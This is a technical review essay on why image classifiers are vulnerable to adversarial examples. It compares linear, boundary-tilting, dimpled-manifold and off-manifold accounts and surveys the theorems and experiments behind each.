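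ReLU networks are not literally linear, though. Their units return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the network a function with many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that many of these pieces tend to lie between an adversarial image and the original, and that the fast gradient sign direction crosses more of them than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. The finding does refute the idea that the two images share one linear piece, but a curve made of a thousand short segments can still be almost straight, so the number of pieces matters less than how much the gradient changes between them.

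Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested this more directly in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). They trained many CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, using several methods and strengths of regularisation, and measured the average size of each network's gradients and how often attacks changed its label. Vulnerability followed gradient size almost perfectly across all the training methods, even though the attacks took many steps and could have exploited curvature. This is good evidence that gradients account for much of the vulnerability at small budgets. But the budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the straight-line approximation still holds at eight brightness steps.

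### Networks with random weights

Some theorems show that near-linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples even before training. To see why in the linear case, suppose the weight vector w is random with length 1, and the input x has length √D, which is typical if each of its D coordinates has size about 1. The score w·x is usually about 1 in size, so a step of length about 1 along or against w changes its sign. For D = 3,072, that step is about 1/55 of the input's length.

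Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for certain deep networks and any fixed input, small l2 perturbations can also fool the network under most random draws of its weights. Their proof required each layer to be far narrower than the one before it, but they conjectured that the result holds without this restriction. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then proved the result for two-layer ReLU networks in general and gave experimental evidence for deeper ones.

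In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the proof to networks of any fixed depth whose layer widths are polynomially related, meaning that no layer is exponentially wider than another. A ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly, but they prove that the network very probably stays close to a linear function within a relatively large ball around the input, and that the approximation improves as the layers get wider. The count of linear pieces doesn't measure this closeness. Later work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), studies convolutional networks.

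A network with random weights has not learned to predict correct labels, so "adversarial" can only mean that the prediction changes. The theorems show that the usual building blocks produce sensitive functions by default, but not whether training removes the sensitivity.

### Attacks confined to some of the dimensions

The linear account also applies when an attacker can change only d of the D inputs, chosen at random. With an l-infinity budget of epsilon, the attacker can move the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights on those d inputs, which on average is d/D of the full sum. Controlling 50 of 500 inputs should therefore move the score about as far as controlling all 500 with a tenth of the budget. Under an l2 budget, the change depends on the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the fraction is √(d/D), or about a third in this example.

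Godfrey and colleagues combine these cases into one formula. If V is the set of directions the attacker can use, and dim V is its dimension, success should depend only on

epsilon × (dim V / D)^(1/q),

where q is the exponent of the dual norm, so q = 1 for l-infinity budgets and q = 2 for l2 budgets. They tested it by running projected gradient descent inside randomly chosen subspaces, some made of random subsets of the pixel values and others of random perpendicular directions. The models were a small network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, which they attacked on 10,000 validation images. For each value of dim V, they plotted the success rate against epsilon, and the curves looked quite different. After they rescaled epsilon by the formula, the curves lay almost on top of one another.

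The formula fits surprisingly well, given that it comes from a linear classifier with two classes and has no adjustable parameters. The attacks became much less successful only when the attacker was limited to fewer than about a tenth of the dimensions. The formula suggests that this threshold depends on how robust the model is. Losing nine tenths of the coordinates is equivalent to cutting an l-infinity budget to a tenth, and an undefended network often fails even at that reduced budget. A model that could withstand the smaller budget should start to benefit from the restriction while the attacker still has more than a tenth of the coordinates.

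The formula works less well for l1 budgets, where q is infinite and the formula predicts that dim V makes no difference. A linear attack with such a budget puts the whole change into the most sensitive coordinate, and a random subset of coordinates may not contain it. Godfrey and colleagues also used only random subspaces, and an attacker who could choose the subspace would probably do better.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had derived the l2 version in 2016. Godfrey and colleagues recount that the 2016 theorems cover linear classifiers and models whose decision boundaries curve in a controlled way. The theorems show that the smallest successful perturbation within a random subspace V is longer than the smallest unrestricted one by a factor of about √(D/dim V). For a single random direction, dim V is 1 and the factor is √D, so an attacker who picks one direction at random would typically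 have to move about 55 times as far on CIFAR-10, and 388 times as far on ImageNet, as one who chooses the best direction.

### Linear regression under attack

In linear regression, the attacker wants to maximise the squared difference between the prediction w·x and the true value y. The original error is y − w·x, and the perturbation can shift the prediction up or down by at most epsilon times the dual norm of w. The worst choice shifts it away from y, so the worst squared error is

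(|y − w·x| + epsilon × dual norm of w)².

A model that averages the brightness of an image with D inputs gives each input a weight of 1/D, so the l1 norm of its weights is 1 for any D. For a CIFAR-10 image, D is 3,072. If the model's estimate is off by 0.1, an attack that changes each input by up to 8/255 raises the squared error from 0.01 to about 0.017. If the weights have size 1/√D instead, the same attack raises it from 0.01 to about 3.4. High dimension therefore makes a linear model vulnerable only if the dual norm of its weights, here the l1 norm, is also large.

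Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the expected squared error under attack is between one and two times the sum of the ordinary expected squared error and epsilon² times the squared dual norm of the weights. In their example, adding features shrinks the first term and increases the second. Let y be a random number with variance 1, and let each of D features equal y/√D plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1/√D. No single feature predicts y well, but giving each one a weight of 1/√D yields a prediction with an expected squared error of only 1/D. The l1 norm of the weights, which is the dual norm for an l-infinity attack, is √D. With 10,000 features, the ordinary error is 0.0001, but an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.01 raises it to just over 1, which is no better than always predicting zero.

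The budget of 0.01 is close to the typical feature size in this example, about 0.014. Ribeiro and Schön point out that if the l2 norm of the whole input stays constant, adding features makes each one smaller, so a fixed l-infinity budget becomes larger relative to each feature. They find the same mismatch hidden in several influential arguments about dimension, including the original linear account.

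They also study overparameterised regression, where there are more features than training examples and many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. A common choice is the solution with the smallest l2 norm. They prove that, for suitably random data with n examples and D features, this norm falls roughly as √(n/D), which makes the model less sensitive to l2 attacks as it gains features. The l1 norm doesn't shrink in the same way. Their explanation rests partly on a conjecture about random projections, which their simulations support but they did not prove.

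In one simulation, 200 training examples had features that were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables, like data near a low-dimensional manifold. Adding features improved ordinary accuracy and resistance to l2 attacks. The damage from l-infinity attacks grew in proportion to the number of features when the l2 norm of the inputs was fixed, but stayed roughly level when the typical largest feature was fixed. Images are closer to the second case, because a pixel value ranges from 0 to 1 at any resolution, so this simulation gives little reason to think that enlarging images necessarily makes them easier to attack.

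Adversarial training of a linear model means choosing the weights that minimise the worst-case error above, averaged over the training data. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that these weights can change suddenly as the attacker's budget grows. Suppose the only training example has an input x of length 1 and a target of 1, and the attacker has an l2 budget of epsilon. The best weights are some multiple a of x, so the prediction is a and the worst-case error is |1 − a| + epsilon × |a|. Raising a from 0 to 1 reduces the first term at a rate of 1 and increases the second at a rate of epsilon. The best choice is therefore a = 1, a perfect fit, when epsilon is below 1, and a = 0, which makes the model ignore its input, when epsilon is above 1.

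With more data there is usually a range of budgets between these extremes. In the overparameterised case, every budget below a threshold gives the same model, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. For larger budgets, training against l-infinity attacks closely resembles the lasso, which penalises the l1 norm of the weights, and training against l2 attacks closely resembles ridge regression, which penalises their squared l2 norm. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues got almost identical weights from the lasso and from l-infinity adversarial training.

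In their examples, adding features made exact fits more robust when the fit minimised the norm dual to the attack. But if the fit minimises the l2 norm and the attacker has an l-infinity budget, their bound on the damage grows with √D. Ribeiro and Schön found a similar problem with ridge regression when each feature shrinks as 1/√D. The l1 norm of the weights kept growing with D however strong they made the penalty, whereas the lasso and l-infinity adversarial training limited it.

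### How vulnerability grows with image size

The original linear account was based on the assumption that the average weight stays the same size as D grows. The effect of an attack would then be proportional to D, so it would be 49 times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this assumption. Before training, programmers usually set each weight at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its unit receives, because this keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. A unit connected to every pixel then has weights of size about 1/√D, as in the first table above, and the effect of an attack grows only as √D, which makes it 7 times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10.

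The same growth provably holds for deep ReLU networks at the start of training, including convolutional ones. The gradient of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths through the network from the pixel to the score, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Wider layers create more paths but have smaller weights, and the two effects cancel. The l2 norm of the gradient therefore doesn't depend on D, while the l1 norm grows as √D. The proof assumes that each ReLU unit switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights, which is a good approximation only before training. It also excludes residual networks, whose layers have shortcut connections.

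To test whether this growth continues after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel. They trained a separate network for each size, with very similar structures and the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √D, and attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range succeeded more often on larger images. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size.

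Adversarial training with projected gradient descent weakened the growth of vulnerability with image size. Strong enough training eliminated the growth, at about the strength where ordinary accuracy began to fall. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted accuracy against vulnerability for each image size, and the curves for the adversarially trained networks were nearly the same. These networks behaved as if they first shrank the images back to 32 pixels per side.

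A second experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, both at their original 256 by 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with image size. But this time, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones. The extra pixels contained real detail, which the networks could use once training had limited their gradients.

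### Does the signal grow too?

Tanay and Griffin, who instead attribute adversarial examples to a tilted decision boundary, object that the difference between the classes' scores grows with D, just as the perturbation's effect does. Suppose two classes differ on average by 0.1 in every coordinate, always in the direction of that coordinate's weight. With weights of size 1/√D, their average scores differ by 0.1 × √D. For D = 3,072, the gap is 5.5, so an attacker has to change a typical image's score by about 2.8 to reach a boundary halfway between the classes. Changing each coordinate by at most 8/255 can move the score by only 1.74. For D = 150,528, the attacker needs a change of 19.4 but can achieve only 12.2. The attack falls short by the same proportion in both cases because √D cancels.

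The objection is clearly right in this example. Many tiny changes add up to a large one, but the many tiny differences between a cat and a dog add up too. Adding coordinates of the same kind therefore makes no difference, and the result depends on whether the classes differ by more than twice the budget in a typical coordinate.

However, the cancellation depends on every weight being aligned with the signal, and the copied-pixel experiment shows what happens when some are not. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side replaces each pixel with 64 identical copies. On any such image, a linear score depends only on the sum of the 64 weights. If the original weight was a, giving each copy a weight of a/64 leaves every score unchanged, and an l-infinity attack is no stronger. But the 64 weights could also include large positive and negative values that add up to a. On an enlarged photograph,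 these large values cancel and don't affect accuracy. An attacker who changes each copy separately can choose the sign of each change so that the effects add up instead.

When an image is enlarged so that each pixel becomes 64 identical copies, the random initial weights are each about an eighth of their original size. Because their signs are random, the 64 weights for one original pixel typically add up to about the size of one original weight, so the signal stays about the same. The sum of their absolute values, which determines the strength of the attack, is about eight times as large. In a linear model without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent doesn't correct this. The 64 copies have the same value in every training image, so their weights receive identical updates and the initial differences between them remain after training.

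## Why can a classifier be right on the data and wrong just beside them?

Training tests a classifier's answers only at the training points. If those points lie on a thin set, its answers just off that set are untested. Even a linear classifier can then be right on every input in the data and wrong very close by.

Suppose the first coordinate of every input is +1 or −1, which gives its class, and all the other coordinates are zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the values of its coordinate in the training data, so the weights on the zero coordinates never move from where they started. Say the first weight is now 1 and the others are still at 0.1. The classifier labels every input correctly, because the other weights only ever multiply zeros. But with n unused coordinates, the l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary is

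1 / √(1 + 0.01 × n).

The distance is 0.30 with 1,000 unused coordinates and 0.03 with 100,000. If the unused weights were zero, it would be 1, which is the best possible because the classes are 2 apart.

Holding the unused weights at 0.1 exaggerates the effect in the l2 norm. With the usual random initialisation, each weight has a size of about 1/√D, so the l2 norm of the unused weights is about 1 for any D and the l2 distance stays near 0.71. The l-infinity distance still shrinks, to about 0.03 with 1,000 unused coordinates and 0.003 with 100,000.

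### The tube around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes this problem in general terms. It assumes that each class has its own manifold and that an attacker may start from any point on it and move by up to epsilon. A robust classifier then has to be right everywhere in the epsilon-tube, the set of all points within epsilon of the data manifold. The tube has the full dimension D however few dimensions the manifold has, so the tube around a thin wire, for example, is a solid cable.

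The decision axis is their ideal boundary between the classes. A ball growing around a point in the input space will, for nearly all points, touch one class before any other. The decision axis consists of the exceptions, the points whose ball reaches two or more classes at once. If epsilon is smaller than the shortest distance from the data to this axis, a classifier that uses the axis as its boundary is right throughout the tube. In the example above, the axis is the set of points whose first coordinate is zero, at a distance of 1 from the data.

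Training doesn't have to find that boundary, because many others also separate the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that high codimension makes the bad ones easier to exploit, since it gives an attacker more directions that lead off the manifold. To test this, they trained networks to separate two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, using 1,000 random points on each. They then repeated this with more and more unused dimensions added. Averaged over 20 networks, robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose, and nearly all the perturbations pointed almost straight off the circles.

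A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, got essentially all of the adversarial examples right at every codimension. When the data lie on a plane, this is because moving an input a distance h perpendicular to the plane adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so the nearest one stays the same. High codimension therefore isn't enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The classifier must also respond to the directions the data don't use, as a trained network does.

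### A different best boundary for each norm

The decision axis depends on how one measures distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work this out for two classes that lie on concentric spheres in D dimensions, with radii r1 and r2. In the l2 norm, the axis is the sphere halfway between them. In the l-infinity norm, a "ball" is a cube, so they rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and grow it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. If the cube has half-width Δ, its upper corners are at height r1 + 2Δ and are displaced by Δ in each of the other D − 1 directions, so

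(D − 1)Δ² + (r1 + 2Δ)² = r2².

With radii of 1 and 3, Δ is 0.93 in two dimensions, 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 3,072. The centre of the cube is on the l-infinity axis, at a distance of Δ from the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier that uses this axis as its boundary can therefore fail after an l2 change of just over 0.05, while one that uses the halfway sphere withstands any l2 change shorter than 1.

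Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no boundary can be best in every norm. I think they are right, but the spheres don't quite prove it. By their measure, the smallest distance from the data to the boundary, the halfway sphere is best in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. It is an l2 distance of 1 from each class, and a change of that length must alter some coordinate by at least 1/√D, so it is at least 1/√D from both classes in the l-infinity norm. No boundary can do better, because the two spheres are only 2/√D apart in that norm along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal.

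Two points, one from each class, are enough to show that a decision boundary can't always be as far as possible from the data in both the l-infinity and l2 norms. Put one point at the origin and the other at (2, 1, …, 1). They are 2 apart in the l-infinity norm, so the best possible l-infinity distance to the boundary is 1. To achieve it, the boundary has to pass between two cubes of half-width 1, centered on the points, that touch along part of a face. That part includes (1, 0, …, 0), whose l2 distance from the origin is only 1. The best possible l2 distance to a boundary is half the l2 distance between the two points, or 27.7 in 3,072 dimensions.

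This affects how to interpret robustness tests. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell recount that a well-known MNIST network, trained against l-infinity attacks, dropped to 35% accuracy under l2 attacks and 0% under L0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change. Schott and colleagues had called this overfitting to one norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do. They add that a model by Schott and colleagues has the opposite weakness, with 80% accuracy under l2 attacks and 8% under l-infinity attacks.

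### Boundary tilting

None of this explains why training would produce a boundary so far from the decision axis. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer average, so its weights point from one class average to the other. They prove that the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples depends only on the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. In the opening example, that angle is 72 degrees with 1,000 unused coordinates and 88 degrees with 100,000.

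In their account, the tilt comes from overfitting. Suppose a second coordinate varies by only ±0.01, and one unusual member of the positive class is at (−0.1, 0.01), on the wrong side of an upright boundary. Weights of 1 and 20 give it a score of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the classifier classifies it correctly. Typical inputs, with a first coordinate of +1 or −1, still have scores between 0.8 and 1.2 in absolute value, so accuracy on them doesn't suffer. But a typical input at (1, 0) is now only 0.05 from the boundary. The second coordinate varies so little in real data that only regularisation, by penalising large weights, limits how heavily the classifier relies on it.

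Tanay and Griffin tested this with support vector machines, linear classifiers that keep the boundary far from the training points while penalising large weights. When the penalty was very strong, the weights approached those of the nearest-centroid classifier and adversarial examples were weakest. When it was very weak, the boundary tilted to fit the training data and strong adversarial examples appeared.

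They also use support vector machines to argue against the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. In one test, the images in both classes were 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly, so any change large enough to fool it also turned the right half visibly grey. This refutes the idea that linearity and high dimension are sufficient for adversarial examples, but not the dual-norm calculation, which correctly predicts that the attacker has to change each of the 5,000 informative pixels by 0.5.

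In another test, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation and added a little noise. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size, and the changes were equally visible. This seems to conflict with a result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose networks became more vulnerable when images were enlarged by copying pixels. The results probably differ because the support vector machine's penalty on large weights spreads the weight evenly among neighbouring pixels, whereas ordinary network training leaves random differences between the weights on copied pixels.

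The main weakness of boundary tilting is that its mathematics covers only linear classifiers, as Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. The linear classifiers in these experiments also weren't very fragile. An l2 change of 4.6 is over five times what a budget of 8/255 allows on MNIST, and Tanay and Griffin themselves stress that it is plainly visible and resembles the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool deep networks on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise. Tilting may well explain those changes too, but experiments on linear classifiers can't show that it does.

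### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose a boundary for deep networks that is curved rather than tilted. The data can be pictured as a horizontal sheet at mid-height in a room, with clusters of red and blue points scattered across it. They claim that training produces a boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between clusters.

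They describe two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet. It starts in a random position, perhaps so far above the sheet that only one colour is on the correct side. Each training step pushes it towards the misclassified points, mostly vertically, and the push weakens once those points are on the correct side. In a slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends around individual clusters. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes quickly with height. For example, if it changes by 100 per unit of height, a boundary 0.01 below a cluster gives that cluster a score of 1.

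The same steep gradient makes adversarial examples easy to find, because a vertical move of just over 0.01 crosses the boundary. The model also explains why the change that turns a cat into "guacamole" contains nothing green or mushy. The attacker moves the image off the sheet, rather than along it towards the distant guacamole photographs. The image ends up in a huge region that the network labels "guacamole", although the images there look nothing like guacamole.

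Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in two dimensions and on points in a plane in three dimensions. Their plots show the boundary first approaching the data and then developing dimples. The boundary can't be plotted in high dimensions, so they measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a 50-layer network during training. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further.

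The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence than the plots. It shows that the boundary gets closer to the images, but a tilted boundary would also be close, so it doesn't show that the boundary has dimples. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the distance was already small before training, which is what one would expect from the theorems about networks with random weights. And on MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations they measured were less perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random perturbations would be.

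### What theorems say about two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of the opening example for networks. The network has one layer of m ReLU units, each with its own weights on the D inputs. It multiplies each unit's output by a fixed coefficient of +1/√m or −1/√m and adds the results. All the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace through the origin. As with the weights on the zero coordinates in the example, training can't change the part of a unit's weights perpendicular to the subspace, so it keeps its random initial value.

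The theorem concerns the gradient of the network's output at any point in the subspace. With high probability, the component of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has an l2 length of at least

√(a × (D − k) / (2D)),

where a is the share of units that are active, meaning that their inputs aren't negative. Melamed and colleagues note that 98 straight directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10. With k = 98, D = 3,072 and half the units active, the gradient off the subspace is at least 0.49. Dividing the output by this gradient suggests that a change about twice as long as the output is large should flip the label. For inputs whose coordinates are about 1 in size, the input itself has a length of about 55.

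A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, so they prove a further theorem that constructs the perturbation. To turn a positive output negative, the attacker adds the off-subspace weights of all the units with negative coefficients and subtracts those of all the units with positive coefficients. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each unit responds mainly to its own term in this sum. The perturbation therefore raises the inputs of all the units with negative coefficients and none of those with positive coefficients. Its direction doesn't depend on the network's input, so one perturbation makes the network misclassify many inputs.

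This further theorem needs a codimension of at least 32(m − 1) log(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden units for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and only about 200 even at ImageNet size. Real data also aren't confined to a flat subspace, and the remaining 10% of the variance in CIFAR-10 would let training change the off-subspace weights to some extent. The theorem is still useful because it identifies a mechanism and a remedy. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights or l2 regularisation can make the network more robust off the subspace. In the opening example with 100,000 unused coordinates, starting the unused weights at 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises the distance to the boundary from 0.03 to 0.30.

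Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability comes from stopping training early. If training continues forever, the weights on the subspace keep growing while the others stay fixed, so the fixed weights eventually stop mattering. That is true, but it can take a very long time. In the opening example, with the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, the first weight grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Bringing the boundary to a distance of 0.9 takes about 700 steps with 1,000 unused coordinates, but more than 10^28 steps with 100,000.

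Haldar and colleagues prove a result that holds even after training has converged, for data that come in clusters. Each cluster is flat and k-dimensional, with its own random offset in the remaining D − k directions. Points in the same cluster have nearly the same coordinate in each of those directions, so the coordinate's weight adds nearly the same amount to all their scores, like a bias term. These weights are therefore useful in training, but an attacker can change the "bias" by changing the coordinate.

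They show that the smallest off-manifold change that fools the network shrinks as D − k grows. For a fixed k, their bound on its l2 norm levels off at a constant, while the bound on its l-infinity norm falls towards zero, roughly as √(log(D − k)/(D − k)). Changes along the manifold can be just as small or slightly smaller in the l2 norm, so the theorem distinguishes off-manifold attacks from on-manifold ones only in the l-infinity norm. The theorem also assumes that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another, which requires k to be more than about ten times the number of clusters. This is a demanding condition, because estimates of k for natural images are often around 20.

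Their experiments are closer to practice. They added a border of grey pixels to MNIST images, which raises D without adding any information. Networks trained on images with wider borders failed under smaller l2 changes, until the effect levelled off as the theorem predicts. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed (29, 30 and 31 by the two-nearest-neighbour method), while vulnerability to l-infinity attacks rose with resolution. The l2 result on MNIST is more informative, because a fixed l-infinity limit allows a larger l2 change when there are more pixels.

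### Learning too slowly off the manifold

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that removing surplus dimensions does not solve the problem. Principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, does not make networks as robust as it should if surplus dimensions were the whole problem.

They later attribute these errors to directions in which each class varies little, rather than to unused directions. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak hardly varies within either class and settles the remaining cases. A classifier with a wide margin has to use both features, but gradient descent learns the beak slowly. The loss curves most steeply along high-variance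 features, so the step size has to be small, and small steps make little progress along low-variance features. If the standard deviation of wing length is 100 times that of the beak feature, learning the beak takes on the order of 10,000 times as many steps as learning wing length.

Haldar and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and for two-layer networks without ReLUs, on data spread evenly over box-shaped regions. If the classes don't overlap along the high-variance features, training quickly reaches a good boundary. If they overlap a little, the loss quickly falls to a low level, roughly proportional to the overlap, then improves slowly. Judging by the loss, training would seem finished while the boundary was still close to the data.

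The account predicts that ordinary training should make networks robust if it goes on long enough. In experiments on MNIST, accuracy on unperturbed images levelled off early, but accuracy under attack kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which adjusts its step size to the curvature in each direction. With that optimiser, the reported accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 0.3 was about 80%, compared with 3.5% in earlier work on ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255. The gains disappeared in networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals.

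I am sceptical of these numbers. Reaching 60% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training would exceed the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for an adversarially trained network. They measured robustness with projected gradient descent, which follows the loss gradient. Training for thousands of epochs at almost zero loss can mask that gradient, because it may become too small for the computer to represent when the network is very confident. AutoAttack, or an attack that works directly on the scores, would show how much of the gain is real.

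### Where the accounts agree and differ

In all five accounts, the boundary passes close to the data because training rewards little besides correct labels on the data. The accounts are also partly compatible. Shamir and colleagues remark that their curved boundary looks tilted if one zooms in on the space between two training points. But the accounts give different causes, and therefore different remedies.

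| Account | Why the boundary is close to the data | What should move it away |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary tilting | Training fits low-variance directions too closely | Stronger regularisation |
| Dimpled manifold | Steep gradients off the manifold make training easier | Limiting the gradients, at some cost in accuracy |
| Linear subspace | Initial weights off the subspace never change | Smaller initial weights or l2 regularisation |
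| Dimension gap | Weights fit each cluster's offset from the others | Fewer surplus dimensions |
| Overlap on the manifold | Training is too slow in low-variance directions | Longer training or a second-order optimiser |

Explanations disagree most about low-variance directions. Tanay and Griffin blame a classifier for relying on them too much, while Haldar and colleagues later blamed it for relying on them too little. Which is right should depend on how far apart the classes are in those directions. A beak is a large difference that varies little, so relying on it is safe. Relying on a coordinate that differs by 0.01 between classes is unsafe under any perturbation budget larger than 0.005. One could measure these gaps in real datasets and check whether longer training or stronger regularisation helps more.

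Running the border experiment on a fully connected network could separate the causes in the two-layer theorems. A black border has the value zero, so training can't change the first-layer weights on it, and sensitivity to border pixels should depend on the size of the initial weights. A grey border has the value 0.5, so its weights do change, acting as biases, and sensitivity could grow during training whatever their initial size. The three-dimensional experiment by Shamir and colleagues resembles the grey border, because their sheet of data is at height 0.5 rather than zero. The published border experiment can't separate the causes because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to the border and the digit.

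Adversarial training provides another way to test these explanations. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, so that the boundary cuts through the manifold at right angles. If so, an input moved straight off the manifold should never reach the boundary. Shamir and colleagues claim that adversarial training only deepens the dimples. If they are right, the same move should still change the label, but after a slightly longer distance.

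## Do adversarial examples lie on the data manifold or off it?

If a classifier fails because training doesn't constrain its answers on inputs away from the data, adversarial examples should lie off the data manifold, which is the set of pictures that a camera or a pen could have produced. If it fails because it hasn't fully learned its task, some should lie on the manifold.

Nobody can directly check whether an adversarial photograph lies on the data manifold. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that the manifold of real-world data is often unknown, so researchers have to estimate its tangent directions. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses and file compression leave their own marks on real photographs, so it is hard to say whether a faintly altered photograph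 could have come from a camera.

Researchers get around this in two ways. Some generate artificial images by a known process, which gives an exact manifold, but only for those images. Others train a generative model on real images and treat whatever it can produce as the manifold, so the accuracy of their answer depends on the accuracy of the model.

### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used both artificial and real datasets. The artificial one, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, at 28 by 28 pixels, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Six numbers determine the transformation, so for a given letter and typeface the manifold has at most six dimensions. The real datasets were EMNIST (a larger dataset similar to MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images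 of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the network had to label "male" or "female").

They attacked small convolutional networks with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and stopping as soon as the label changed. To measure how far an adversarial FONTS image was from the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the six numbers that gave the closest clean image. For the 4,377 adversarial examples they tested, the closest clean image was almost always the one the attack had started from. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold.

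The process that generates handwriting isn't known, so for EMNIST the manifold near each test image was approximated by a flat subspace through that image, spanned by the directions from it to 50 neighbouring images. Again, the 3,837 adversarial examples measured seemed to leave the manifold almost at right angles.

This shows that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they fool the network because they leave it. Almost any small change to an image moves it off a low-dimensional manifold. A random perturbation of a 784-pixel image would have about 99.6% of its length perpendicular to a six-dimensional manifold, and about 97% perpendicular to a 50-dimensional subspace. Adversarial perturbations may even be less perpendicular than random ones, as Shamir and colleagues found on MNIST and ImageNet. The small part of the perturbation that runs along the manifold could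 still cause much of the misclassification. A better test is to restrict the attack to the manifold and measure how often it still succeeds.

### Searching along the manifold

A generative model builds each picture from a list of latent numbers, and the set of all such lists is its latent space. An attacker who changes the latent numbers instead of the pixels stays on the manifold if the model is accurate.

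For FONTS, Stutz and colleagues could use the true transformation numbers. For the other datasets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN, a combination of two kinds of generative network, for each class. Its encoder compresses an image into ten latent numbers, and its decoder turns them back into an image. The attack encodes a test image, then changes each latent number by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss on the decoded image. Because each decoder has learned from only one class, they assume that the new image still belongs to that class.

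Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples on all the datasets, though these were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. Ordinary perturbations looked like random noise, whereas the on-manifold changes affected the picture's content. For example, an 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar. They consider the results perceptually close to the originals, but they limited only the change to the latent variables, not the change to each pixel. Some on-manifold examples may therefore exceed the usual pixel limit.

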